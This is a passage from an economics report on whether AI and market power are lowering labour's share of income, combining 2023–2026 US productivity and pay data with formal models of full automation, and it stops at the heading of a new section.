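In Allen's account of industrial Britain, and in Lewis's model, higher profits fund more investment, which makes growth faster. Profits from market power may not have this effect. A firm that earns more by raising its prices sells less than it otherwise would, so it needs less equipment, and building another factory would push its prices down. Labour's share can then fall while investment and growth are weak.

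There is some evidence of this in the United States. De Loecker and colleagues cite research by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who found that concentration rose mainly because domestic competition declined, and that firms then invested less, especially the leaders in each industry. In manufacturing, investment rose in response to competition from China. A lack of money probably does not explain weak investment elsewhere. Karabarbounis reports that companies have kept so much of their extra income that the corporate sector as a whole could pay for all its investment from retained earnings.

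The shortfall in investment may be modest, however, because most of the apparent shortfall disappears if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is low. Barkai's figures imply that capital rose by about 11 per cent relative to output between 1984 and 2014. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lower cost of capital should have raised it by about 19 per cent. A 15 per cent rise in markups, roughly what his profit estimates imply, would account for the difference. A single rise in markups would also slow growth only until the capital stock had adjusted.

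If superstar firms win by being more productive, growth should speed up as they expand. In *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) needed both better technology and weaker competition to reproduce the American data since 1980. In their model, higher prices and overheads more than cancel the gains from sales moving to more productive firms. A loss of workers' bargaining power may not affect growth, since in the simplest case it only changes how the same income is divided.

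## Whether AI is already lowering labour's share

AI could lower labour's share in several of the ways already described, by automating tasks, enriching the largest firms and making workers easier to replace. In the United States, its spread since 2023 has coincided with faster productivity growth, very large investment and record lows in labour's share. This timing doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, much of which has more ordinary explanations.

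### Productivity and pay since 2023

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.0 per cent in 2023, according to CME Group, and by 3.0 per cent in 2024 and 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1 per cent for growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for growth within that quarter. BLS raised the quarterly rate to 4.9 per cent in December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). If earlier quarters didn't change, growth over the year was about 2.4 per cent.

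These rates are high only by recent standards. Productivity growth averaged 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, compared with 2.1 per cent since 1947. It also averaged 2.1 per cent from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, because faster growth since 2023 made up for an earlier weak spell. The Indeed Hiring Lab attributes that spell to a surge of hiring in 2022, which lowered output per hour.

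Labour's share falls when hourly pay, adjusted for changes in the prices firms charge, grows more slowly than output per hour. The table applies this identity to the figures BLS published in August 2026.

| Change in | Q1 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +5.4% | +3.7% | +9.3% |
| Output prices | +2.4% | +4.9% | +7.5% |
| Hourly pay in output prices | +2.9% | −1.2% | +1.7% |
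| Output per hour | +3.1% | +2.2% | +5.4% |
| Labour's share, relative to its own level | −0.2% | −3.3% | −3.5% |

Until the middle of 2025, productivity grew by nearly 2.5 per cent a year, pay kept up, and labour's share barely moved. Over the next year, productivity grew slightly more slowly, but labour's share fell because output prices began to rise faster and pay did not.

How much of the fall came from fast productivity growth depends on the growth rate taken as normal. If pay and productivity would both normally have grown by 1.5 per cent a year, as productivity did before the pandemic, productivity rose about 1.9 per cent more than normal over the whole period and pay about 1.7 per cent less. Each then accounts for roughly half of the fall. If normal growth is the long-run rate of 2.1 per cent, slow pay growth accounts for about 85 per cent of the fall.

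The jump in prices had at least one cause unrelated to AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, says oil drove inflation that spring and summer. Higher oil prices raise the income of American oil producers, and labour receives only about a third of value added in mining and oil. Labour's national share can therefore fall even if no firm changes how it uses or pays its workers.

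In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, most of the fall in labour's share came from productivity growth that pay didn't match. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent. Together with the drop in the official labour-share index from 94.4 to 93.7, this implies that hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, rose by about 0.1 per cent in the quarter while output per hour rose by 0.9 per cent. The December revision raised the estimate of productivity growth. Quarterly productivity is too volatile for one quarter's figures to count as a new trend.

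All these proportions are provisional. September's revision of the national accounts roughly halved the fall over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so some of the components in the table must have changed too.

### Four ways AI could lower the share

AI can replace workers, which the task model counts as automation. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that capital's share should rise because AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations and their price is falling fast. He considers a falling labour share the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents.

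AI can also hold down pay without replacing anyone, much as the threat of moving production abroad can. A firm that could replace a worker with an AI system loses less if the worker leaves, so it can pay the worker less.

Large profits at AI and chip companies would lower labour's share of national income even if every other employer kept paying workers the same share of its income. Investment in data centres also moves income towards buildings and equipment that need few people to run them. These two effects would leave different evidence.

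| How AI acts | Evidence across industries | Evidence across firms |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces workers | Share falls most where AI can do much of the work, and hours fall relative to output | Share falls at firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that don't |
| Weakens workers' bargaining position | Pay lags in exposed occupations although hours hold up | Pay lags even at firms that have not adopted AI |
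| Raises profits at AI and chip firms | Share falls in a few industries | A few firms with low labour shares grow, while the typical firm's share is steady |
| Shifts investment to data centres | Share falls where firms own many servers, but by less after depreciation | Depreciation rises faster than other costs |

The national figures are compatible with AI replacing some workers. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output rose 2.5 per cent while hours rose only 0.2 per cent. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and Reuters suggests strong productivity growth could explain this. Manufacturing doesn't seem to be the source, since its productivity grew by only 0.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter while its hourly pay grew by 4.5 per cent. This pattern fits replacement by AI, because much of the work AI can do is in offices, but any other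 improvement in services would fit too. Slow growth in the number of people available for work would also hold hours down.

Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, writes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the five years since employers scrambled for staff during the pandemic. Part of that period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI may have added to the deterioration since then but can't have started it.

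Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. The jump was sudden and came as output prices rose at an annual rate of 7 per cent, so it looks more like an effect of prices than of AI gradually taking over tasks. Economists would have to recalculate the national share without AI and chip firms to tell whether those firms were responsible.

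Before that jump, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, non-financial corporations' prices rose by 2.4 per cent, according to BLS. Their labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.2 per cent, while their profits per unit rose by 6.8 per cent and their other costs per unit, chiefly depreciation, interest and taxes on production, rose by 5.1 per cent. AI profits and data centres could both have contributed to this pattern, but so could higher markups and import duties.

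The data-centre boom has probably had little effect on labour's share so far, because the United States imports so much of the equipment. Roytburg cites the economist Joseph Politano's figures, which put net imports of large computers at a yearly rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. GDP counts an imported server as investment and then subtracts the same amount as an import, so buying it doesn't change GDP or the wage bill. The building work, however, employs people. The effect comes later, when the servers start to earn income. If they last five years, a year's imports at that rate must bring in $90 billion annually, or about 0.3 per cent of GDP, just to cover depreciation. If all of that were extra income and none went to pay, it would lower labour's share by about 0.15 points. The effect would grow with each further year of purchases and with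 any profit the servers earned.

### Who thinks AI is responsible

Those who think AI is already lowering labour's share rely mostly on timing. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked strong productivity growth and lower labour costs in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. Phillips mentions researchers who believe that AI is already squeezing pay while raising profits and share prices. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* claims more cautiously that AI is likely to add to a shift towards capital that began in the 1980s.

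Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains largely predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and firms cutting back after hiring too many people when the pandemic eased. But he thinks AI has so far made profits more concentrated, as railways did in the nineteenth century and the internet did in the 1990s. Cheaper software later spread through the economy in the 1990s and pay rose, but Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same course, and he thinks labour's share could fall below 50 per cent.

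The evidence on timing supports him on productivity. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared and too early for businesses to have reorganised much work around it. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return on capital in non-financial corporations has been unusually high, but that it shifted higher around the pandemic. If AI were the main cause, the return should have risen later, as more firms adopted AI.

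Despite his view of what AI agents should do, Prakken finds no effect of AI on labour's share yet. He objects that the BLS includes taxes on production in the denominator, which matters more now that customs duties have surged. Suppose output is worth 100, of which workers receive 54, owners 37 and the government 9. If higher duties raise the government's receipts to 10 and the value of output to 101, labour's share on the BLS measure falls from 54 to about 53.5 per cent, even though workers still receive about 59 per cent of the income that goes to workers and owners. After removing these taxes, Prakken found no decline in labour's share between late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

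This is the best argument against blaming AI, because it removes most of the recent fall that needs explaining. But it doesn't cover the drop in the second and third quarters of 2026, and Prakken acknowledges that an economy-wide average could hide effects in vulnerable industries.

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala attributed about 40 per cent of the 7.5-point fall in labour's share since the 1990s to how it is measured, according to *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two of his three corrections, for business owners who report pay as profit and for faster depreciation, are familiar from the debate over the long decline. The third is for pay in shares, which the official data count when employees gain full rights to the shares or exercise their options, not when the employer grants them. A firm that moves pay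 from salaries into shares will therefore report less labour income at first. Technology companies pay heavily in shares, so the AI boom could increase this distortion.

Duggirala attributes the other 4.5 points mainly to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power. AI could now be contributing to all three, but most of that 4.5-point fall happened before AI was widely used, so his estimate is better evidence about the long decline than about the past two years.

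Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that workers displaced by AI will move to other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology. She supports this with a model of tax revenue, in which the government collects about $4.7 trillion when labour's share is 57 per cent. Economic growth would raise that to about $4.9 trillion a year later, so labour's share would have to fall to roughly 52 per cent within the year to cancel the gain. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

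The model leaves out any tax on the extra capital income, so it probably overstates the loss of revenue, which strengthens Long's conclusion about taxes. But it only calculates the effects of a fall in labour's share and doesn't test whether AI will cause one. Her historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because labour's share can fall at full employment if displaced workers all find new jobs while machines take over a larger part of production. Long calls the share relatively stable because it mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, but that seven-point range is as wide as the postwar decline other economists are trying to explain.

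### AI patents in European regions

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (*Unslicing the pie*, 2024) tested the link between AI and labour's share more directly by comparing 273 European regions between 2000 and 2017. They measured AI by each region's accumulated AI patent applications per worker, and labour's share by employees' pay divided by the region's value added. Their main regression adjusts for fixed differences between regions and for changes that affected all regions in the same year, and separates long-run from short-run effects. Some versions also adjust for productivity, physical capital and research spending.

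Labour's share fell further in regions where AI patents grew faster. For each doubling of a region's AI patents, the share fell by 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, or roughly 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points from an average of 52 per cent. The effect was larger after the 2008 financial crisis, at about 2.5 per cent. Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered labour's share by 0.20 to 0.46 percentage points in total.

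Regions with low labour shares might be more likely to invent AI, so the study tested whether AI was the cause. It compared how labour's share changed after a region's first AI patent with how it changed in regions that never had one, and concluded that AI innovation lowered labour's share. Workers with high and medium levels of education lost more than those with little education. This fits the study's model, in which AI replaces highly educated workers the way industrial robots replace less educated ones.

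The study measures where firms invent AI, not where they use it. A company that patents a successful system may earn large profits from customers elsewhere, which would lower labour's share in its home region without replacing anyone there. Minniti and colleagues find that market concentration doesn't explain their result, but patent counts can't show which workers, if any, the inventions replaced. The patents were also spread very unevenly. The median region had less than a tenth of the average number per worker, so a doubling could mean a handful of inventions in one region and hundreds in another. Because the data end in 2017, they cover an earlier kind of AI, which mostly classified images and made predictions from data. The result makes it more plausible that today's far more capable systems lower labour's share, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

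### How much of the fall AI can explain

If AI caused all the productivity growth above 1.5 per cent a year between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, and none of it raised pay, AI would have lowered labour's share by about one percentage point. The total fall was 1.9 points in the accounts before they were revised. AI's true contribution is probably much smaller, because part of the extra growth was a recovery from the overhiring of 2022 and part came from older kinds of automation.

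AI could have lowered labour's share in ways this calculation misses, by discouraging workers from pressing for raises to match inflation or by enriching a few technology companies. National totals aren't enough to measure these effects. That requires comparing firms and industries that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, using data from after 2022. For now, it is plausible that AI contributed a few tenths of a point or nothing at all.

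Either would be small compared with the earlier decline. According to Axios, employees' pay fell from 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4 per cent before the record lows of 2026, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent. On Prakken's measure, which excludes production taxes, labour's share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

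## What full automation would do to labour's share

So far, automation has always left some work that only people could do. Full automation would mean that machines could do every task as well and as cheaply as people. No economy has come close to this, so economists rely on models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that labour's share would approach zero under full automation. They don't predict when that would happen. Their argument has three premises:

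- Machines can do every task, or make a close substitute for anything that people make.
- Machines can build more machines.
- Capital can therefore keep accumulating without running short of workers.

Trammell and Patel accept the usual view that capital and labour have been gross complements until now, which has limited capital's share. In their example, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. But if a robot can swing it, the return on hammers no longer has to fall, and workers lose the scarcity that used to raise their pay.

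The shortage of workers has also limited growth. In the textbook model, this is why extra saving speeds up growth only for a while. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. Suppose machines worth 100 produce 30 a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and 5 wears out. The stock of machines then grows by 10 per cent a year as long as the owners keep reinvesting. If better technology raises yearly output to 40, the stock grows by 15 per cent a year from then on. Growth can therefore accelerate as long as technology improves. Trammell and Patel note that growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady, and take this as evidence that labour is still a bottleneck.

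If workers earn 60 and owners 40 in the first year, and labour income stays at 60 while capital income grows by 10 per cent a year, labour's share falls every year.

| Years later | Labour income | Capital income | Labour's share | Growth of total income over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 60 | 104 | 37% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 60 | 269 | 18% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 60 | 698 | 8% | 9.2% |
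| 50 | 60 | 4,696 | 1% | 9.9% |

After 30 years labour's share is about 8 per cent, although workers earn what they did at the start. If their pay had grown by 2 per cent a year, they would earn 81 per cent more, but their share would still be only 13 per cent. Growth speeds up and labour's share falls because the fast-growing part of income becomes a larger part of the total. The faster growth doesn't itself cause the fall, which fits the common-cause claim.

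The arithmetic is simple, but critics dispute its assumption that capital income can grow by 10 per cent a year for decades.

### Tasks that only people can do

Labour's share could stay high if even a few essential tasks were impossible to automate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later called such tasks "weak links".

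Suppose production again requires ten tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Machines do nine of the tasks and people do one, and at first every task gets the same amount of work. Machines then become more plentiful while the number of people stays the same.

| Amount of work machines do | Total output | Labour's share | Workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in each of nine tasks | 1.0 | 10% | 1 |
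| 10 units in each of nine tasks | 5.3 | 53% | 28 |
| 100 units in each of nine tasks | 9.2 | 92% | 84 |
| The same 900 units, but machines can now do the tenth task too | 90.1 | 0.1% | 1 |

In the first three rows, labour's share rises as machines multiply, because everything the machines make must be combined with the one thing that people provide. But output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however many machines there are. This bottleneck also limits growth, so it can't protect labour's share in an economy that grows explosively. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share could rise while people remain a bottleneck.

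Once machines can do the tenth task, their owners spread them over all ten, and output rises almost tenfold. People now do one unit of work out of 901, and their pay falls back to its starting level. If the tenth task took ten times as much machine capacity as each of the others, pay would be about seven times its starting level, but labour's share would still be only about 1 per cent. A high labour share in a partly automated economy is therefore weak evidence that the share would stay high under full automation.

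Labour's share can fall even if some tasks are left to people. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include crafts or hospitality, can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. But wages for that work can't exceed the cost of having a machine do it, because employers would otherwise switch to the machine.

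Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this is true of sport, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle and achievement. They add that output can grow without limit even if athletes keep their jobs, as long as machines can do the tasks that such growth requires. Labour's share would then depend on how much of their growing income people spent on the athletes.

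### Paying for human work as such

Trammell considers this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He begins with a case in which labour's share stays high although machines can imitate people perfectly. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person consumes and L the amount of human service. Satisfaction is:

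satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human service only one, so people could live well without any human service. But the more machine-made goods people have, the less satisfaction each extra unit adds. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect the satisfaction that one more unit of each would add. Labour then receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

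Trammell treats what people consume and what they use as capital as separate products. Machines can then build machines without human help, and capital can grow very fast, while people spend most of their income on concerts and other services they want from humans. Labour's share would still be high, even though two of the premises in his essay with Patel would hold. Most growth models rule out this result because they treat everything the economy makes as a single product, which people can either consume or use as capital. In such a model, labour can stay a bottleneck only if machines can't be made without it.

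He nevertheless thinks that labour's share would probably approach zero. Human work would stay scarce, but so would natural beaches, patented products and raw materials, and people might spend their money on those instead. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while pay in arts, entertainment and recreation makes up less than 0.6 per cent. Some spending also depends on what rivals spend, so a company may keep buying more legal services, marketing or computer security however cheap these become.

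Human service also takes the customer's time. Someone who could spend an evening on far better machine-made entertainment might turn down a human performance even if it were free. This would reduce demand for human work even if nobody disliked it.

Trammell's most persuasive reason is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singing would eventually take up all spending, since people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but people went on to develop cars and smartphones. No other company can sell Coca-Cola's original drink, yet its share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept introducing new drinks. Joachim Hubmer found the same pattern for labour as a whole. Richer Americans spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to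 make, but labour's share fell as the country got richer because new technology kept creating new uses for capital.

This evidence is indirect, since none of those products competed with people on the basis of being human. Spectators still prefer to watch people play chess, although computers play it far better. The small wage bill in the arts also understates the possible demand, because nobody knows how much of what people pay for nursing, teaching or therapy is for the presence of a person. If people always spent a tenth of national income on services because a human provides them, labour's share couldn't fall below about a tenth, though that is far below today's level. Trammell points out that a few star performers could receive most of the money, leaving the typical worker's share close to zero.

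### Whether capital can keep accumulating

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether capital would grow without limit. He finds it plausible that AI will make machines easier to substitute for workers and so raise capital's share. But that share could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop there. For it to approach 100 per cent while labour still has some value, the return on an extra machine must exceed the return savers require, no matter how many machines already exist.

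Savers require a return high enough to replace capital that wears out or becomes obsolete, plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return drops below that total, they consume instead, and capital stops growing.

The production function used earlier for capital deepening shows roughly how demanding this condition is. Suppose technology doesn't change, the capital-output ratio starts at 3 and capital's share starts at 35 per cent, so that 100 of capital earns 11.7 a year. Savers need 8, of which 5 covers depreciation and 3 rewards them for waiting.

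| Elasticity of substitution | Lowest possible yearly return on 100 of capital | Labour's share once accumulation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 49% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 26% |
| 5 | 9.0 | Accumulation never stops, and the share approaches zero |

An elasticity above one is therefore not enough to bring labour's share close to zero. In this example it would have to be above about 3.8, far higher than any of the estimates for existing technology. Albrecht says Trammell and Patel overlook a scenario like the one in the middle rows, where capital's share rises to perhaps 50, 60 or 70 per cent and labour still matters.

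Albrecht's objection is stronger for the period before full automation than for full automation. If machines could do every task, the elasticity might be far above 5. Better technology also raises the lowest possible return. With an elasticity of 2, doubling machines' productivity would raise it from 4.1 to 8.2, just above what savers need. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, workers in a competitive market would still earn what it cost to have machines do the same work, contrary to Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless. Labour's share would therefore approach zero only as machines came to outnumber people.

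He argues that rapid progress could undermine capital accumulation by making equipment obsolete. AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value in a year, so savers who want 3 per cent for waiting would need a return of 33 per cent. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, a stock worth 100 would have to produce 80 a year rather than 30 to keep growing by 10 per cent. But much of this loss occurs because newer machines do more for the same money. An old chip can lose most of its resale value and still do as many calculations as before, and the money spent on replacing it buys a better one. The stock's productive capacity can therefore grow much faster than its market value.

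The supply chain could be a more serious obstacle. If people still had to do one essential step in mining, chip-making or construction, the number of workers would again limit how fast capital could grow.

Land, energy and materials could also run short. Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 per cent of the world's income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect resources to become the main constraint only if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the planet. Thompson and colleagues are less confident and suggest that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth whatever AI can do.

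Such limits would slow growth without necessarily protecting labour's share. Suppose land and energy receive 30 per cent of income, and machines do twenty times as much work as people. Labour then gets 1/21 of the remaining 70 per cent, or 3.3 per cent of income. The owners of land and energy gain from the scarcity, and their income is part of capital's share.

### What the formal models find

Restrepo starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. If AI does all the work that people do, output in the long run is:

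output = A × (computing power + human work)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power, and human work is measured as the computing power needed to replace it. Before AGI, machines made workers more productive, but in this equation they only add to what workers do. Labour's share is human work divided by the sum in brackets, so it approaches zero as computing power grows.

In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing power, or faster if AI also does scientific research. If AI does research, computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, and the exponent for how quickly ideas become harder to find is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. Growth accelerates without limit only if the growth of computing power does.

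Under full automation, workers would earn the value of the computing power their work saves, so their pay would stop keeping up with output. Restrepo shows that total pay would still be no lower than in an economy without AI. If it were lower, a group of workers could leave and produce as people did before AI. This assumes that the group wouldn't need land or other scarce resources that the AI economy would also use. Thompson and colleagues add that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could be better off than before any automation but worse off than they are now.

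Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the transition as a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which machines gradually take over more complex tasks. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but if the complexity of what people can do is limited, wages collapse once machines reach that limit. They can fall earlier if automation spreads faster than capital accumulates, because displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks before enough new capital exists to raise their productivity. A collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's result. In the ten-task example, pay falls from 84 to 1 when machines learn the last task, but it ends no lower than it began.

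In Restrepo's model, the speed of the transition also affects pay. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, total pay rises throughout and workers move gradually to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but automation requires better algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a task at once. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn very high wages for a time, then suddenly lose that premium.

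Ray and Mookherjee (2020), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, also find that labour's share approaches zero if robots can in effect reproduce themselves. People can save and accumulate machines indefinitely, but they can't accumulate their own labour in the same way. Average income keeps growing, and wages may grow without limit too.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that pay can rise while labour's share falls if machines can replace people but still make them more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and equal weights on capital and labour, labour's share is 50 per cent when there is one machine per worker. With 100 machines per worker, the share falls to 9 per cent, but pay is 5.5 times its starting level. With 10,000, the share is 1 per cent and pay is about 50 times its starting level.

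Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, argue that workers' savings fund some of the investment that automation needs. If automation cuts workers' incomes too quickly, it can lose this funding before other sources can replace it. Breakaway is the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and AI can pay for all the investment that further automation requires.

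Suppose the owners of physical capital and AI earn 100 a year from them and save 30, but automation needs 36 of investment. The other 6 has to come from workers. If the owners' income rises to 120 and they still save 30% of it, they can fund all 36 themselves, and automation no longer depends on what workers earn. This breakaway could happen well before machines can do everything. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can make it easier even when automation lowers output, because income moves to the owners whose savings fund the investment.

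In the model, the effect of AI on labour income depends on how easily AI can replace people. If physical capital receives 35 per cent of income, more AI lowers labour income when the elasticity of substitution between human work and AI is above about 2.9, and raises it below that level. Close to full automation, total labour income can fall while pay in the remaining jobs rises. Suppose the part of production that needs people shrinks from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and better tools and more capital triple what human work earns in each remaining task. About a tenth of the jobs survive, each paying three times as much, so total labour income falls by 70 per cent.

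| Model | Main assumption | Growth | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Machines do every task and build more machines | Accelerates as technology improves | Could be very high | Approaches zero |
| Albrecht's middle scenario | Returns on capital eventually fall below what savers require | Capital accumulation stops adding to it | Workers still add value | Falls to perhaps 30–50% |
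| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and computing power grows without limit | Matches computing power, or exceeds it if AI does research | Stop keeping up with output | Approaches zero |
| Korinek and Suh, endless supply of harder tasks | Machines never catch up with people completely | Continues unless a scarce resource limits it | May rise forever | Depends on how fast machines take over tasks |
| Korinek and Suh, limited task complexity | Machines eventually do everything | Continues unless a scarce resource limits it | Collapse | Approaches zero if output keeps growing |
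| Ray and Mookherjee | Robots can reproduce themselves | Continues in the long run | May rise without limit | Approaches zero |
| Edhan and Hellman | Automation has to attract enough savings | Not the subject of their results | Total can fall while pay per remaining job rises | Approaches zero if AI comes to dominate human work |

These results are only partly independent, because the models in which labour's share approaches zero all assume that machines can multiply much faster than people and that buyers don't insist on human work. The models differ mainly on wages, which depend on whether machines still make people more productive and on how much it costs to replace people with machines.

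### How long the fall could take

AGI wouldn't immediately bring labour's share close to zero, because it would take time to build enough machines. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21. At the lower figure, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, 80,000 times as many as the world's computers can. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, computing power would have to double about 16 times before machines could do as much work as people. At the higher figure, it would have to double about 23 times.

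This is a rough guide, since AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Similar progress would shorten the wait considerably. They also warn that chips are improving more slowly than before, so further growth in computing power may require much more spending.

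Cost can delay automation after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the analysis may underestimate how quickly automation will spread, but cost could still make labour's share fall slowly even after machines can do every task.

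Labour's share also depends on how many people keep working. If half the workers in the 30-year example stopped, labour income would be 30 instead of 60, and labour's share would end at 4 per cent instead of 8. In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers would raise the pay of those who remained, but under full automation it would hardly do so, because employers could use machines instead.

Forecasts for the next few years assume much less than full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the period to 2030, in which AI takes over a growing part of cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

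## Whether workers lose when their share falls

In several models of full automation, workers' pay rises while their share of income approaches zero. This is possible because total labour income is labour's share multiplied by the economy's income, so it rises whenever income grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If income doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, labour income rises from 60 to 80.

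The growth required for workers to break even is the old share divided by the new one, minus one. A fall from 60 to 50 per cent requires growth of 20 per cent. The same ten-point fall requires more growth when the starting share is lower. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent requires growth of 25 per cent, and a fall from 20 to 10 per cent requires growth of 100 per cent.

By this test, the average American worker has gained since 2000. The official labour share fell from 63.9 per cent at the start of that year to about 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so output per hour had to rise by about 21 per cent to keep real hourly pay from falling. It rose by about 55 per cent, according to *The widening productivity-pay gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Over a single year, the result can be close. On the first estimates for the year to the second quarter of 2026,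 labour's share fell by proportionally more than output grew, so real labour income fell by about 1 per cent. With the revised fall in the share and the same output growth, real labour income rose slightly.

Workers can be better off than before but worse off than they might have been. If labour's share were still at its 2000 level and output were the same as today, American pay would be about a fifth higher. But output might not have reached today's level without the changes that lowered the share, so whether workers lost depends on how much those changes added to growth.

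### From total labour income to the typical wage

Total labour income can rise without raising the typical wage. Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million in total, and the total rises to $8 million. If they share it equally, each earns $80,000. If the ten best-paid workers take $3 million, the other 90 earn about $55,600 each on average, less than before. If 20 workers lose their jobs and the other 80 share the $8 million, average pay per job rises to $100,000, but 20 people earn nothing.

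EPI compares productivity with the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 per cent of the private-sector workforce. Pay includes benefits, and both series are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1979 to start of 2000 | +26% | +3% |
| Start of 2000 to third quarter of 2026 | +55% | +29% |

Typical pay did worst in the first period, when labour's official share was fairly steady. Most of the gains that typical workers missed must therefore have gone to better-paid employees. Since 2000 typical pay has fallen behind productivity by a further 17 per cent, about as much as the fall in labour's share implies. The match is partly coincidence, because EPI's productivity series and the official share differ in coverage and in how they treat depreciation. But labour's share has clearly been a better guide to typical pay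 since 2000 than it was before, when it was a poor one.

EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) attributes the whole gap to policy, including weaker labour law and smaller and less frequent minimum wage rises. It also notes that productivity growth slowed after 1979, so most workers got a smaller share of slower growth.

### The case that a lower share raises wages

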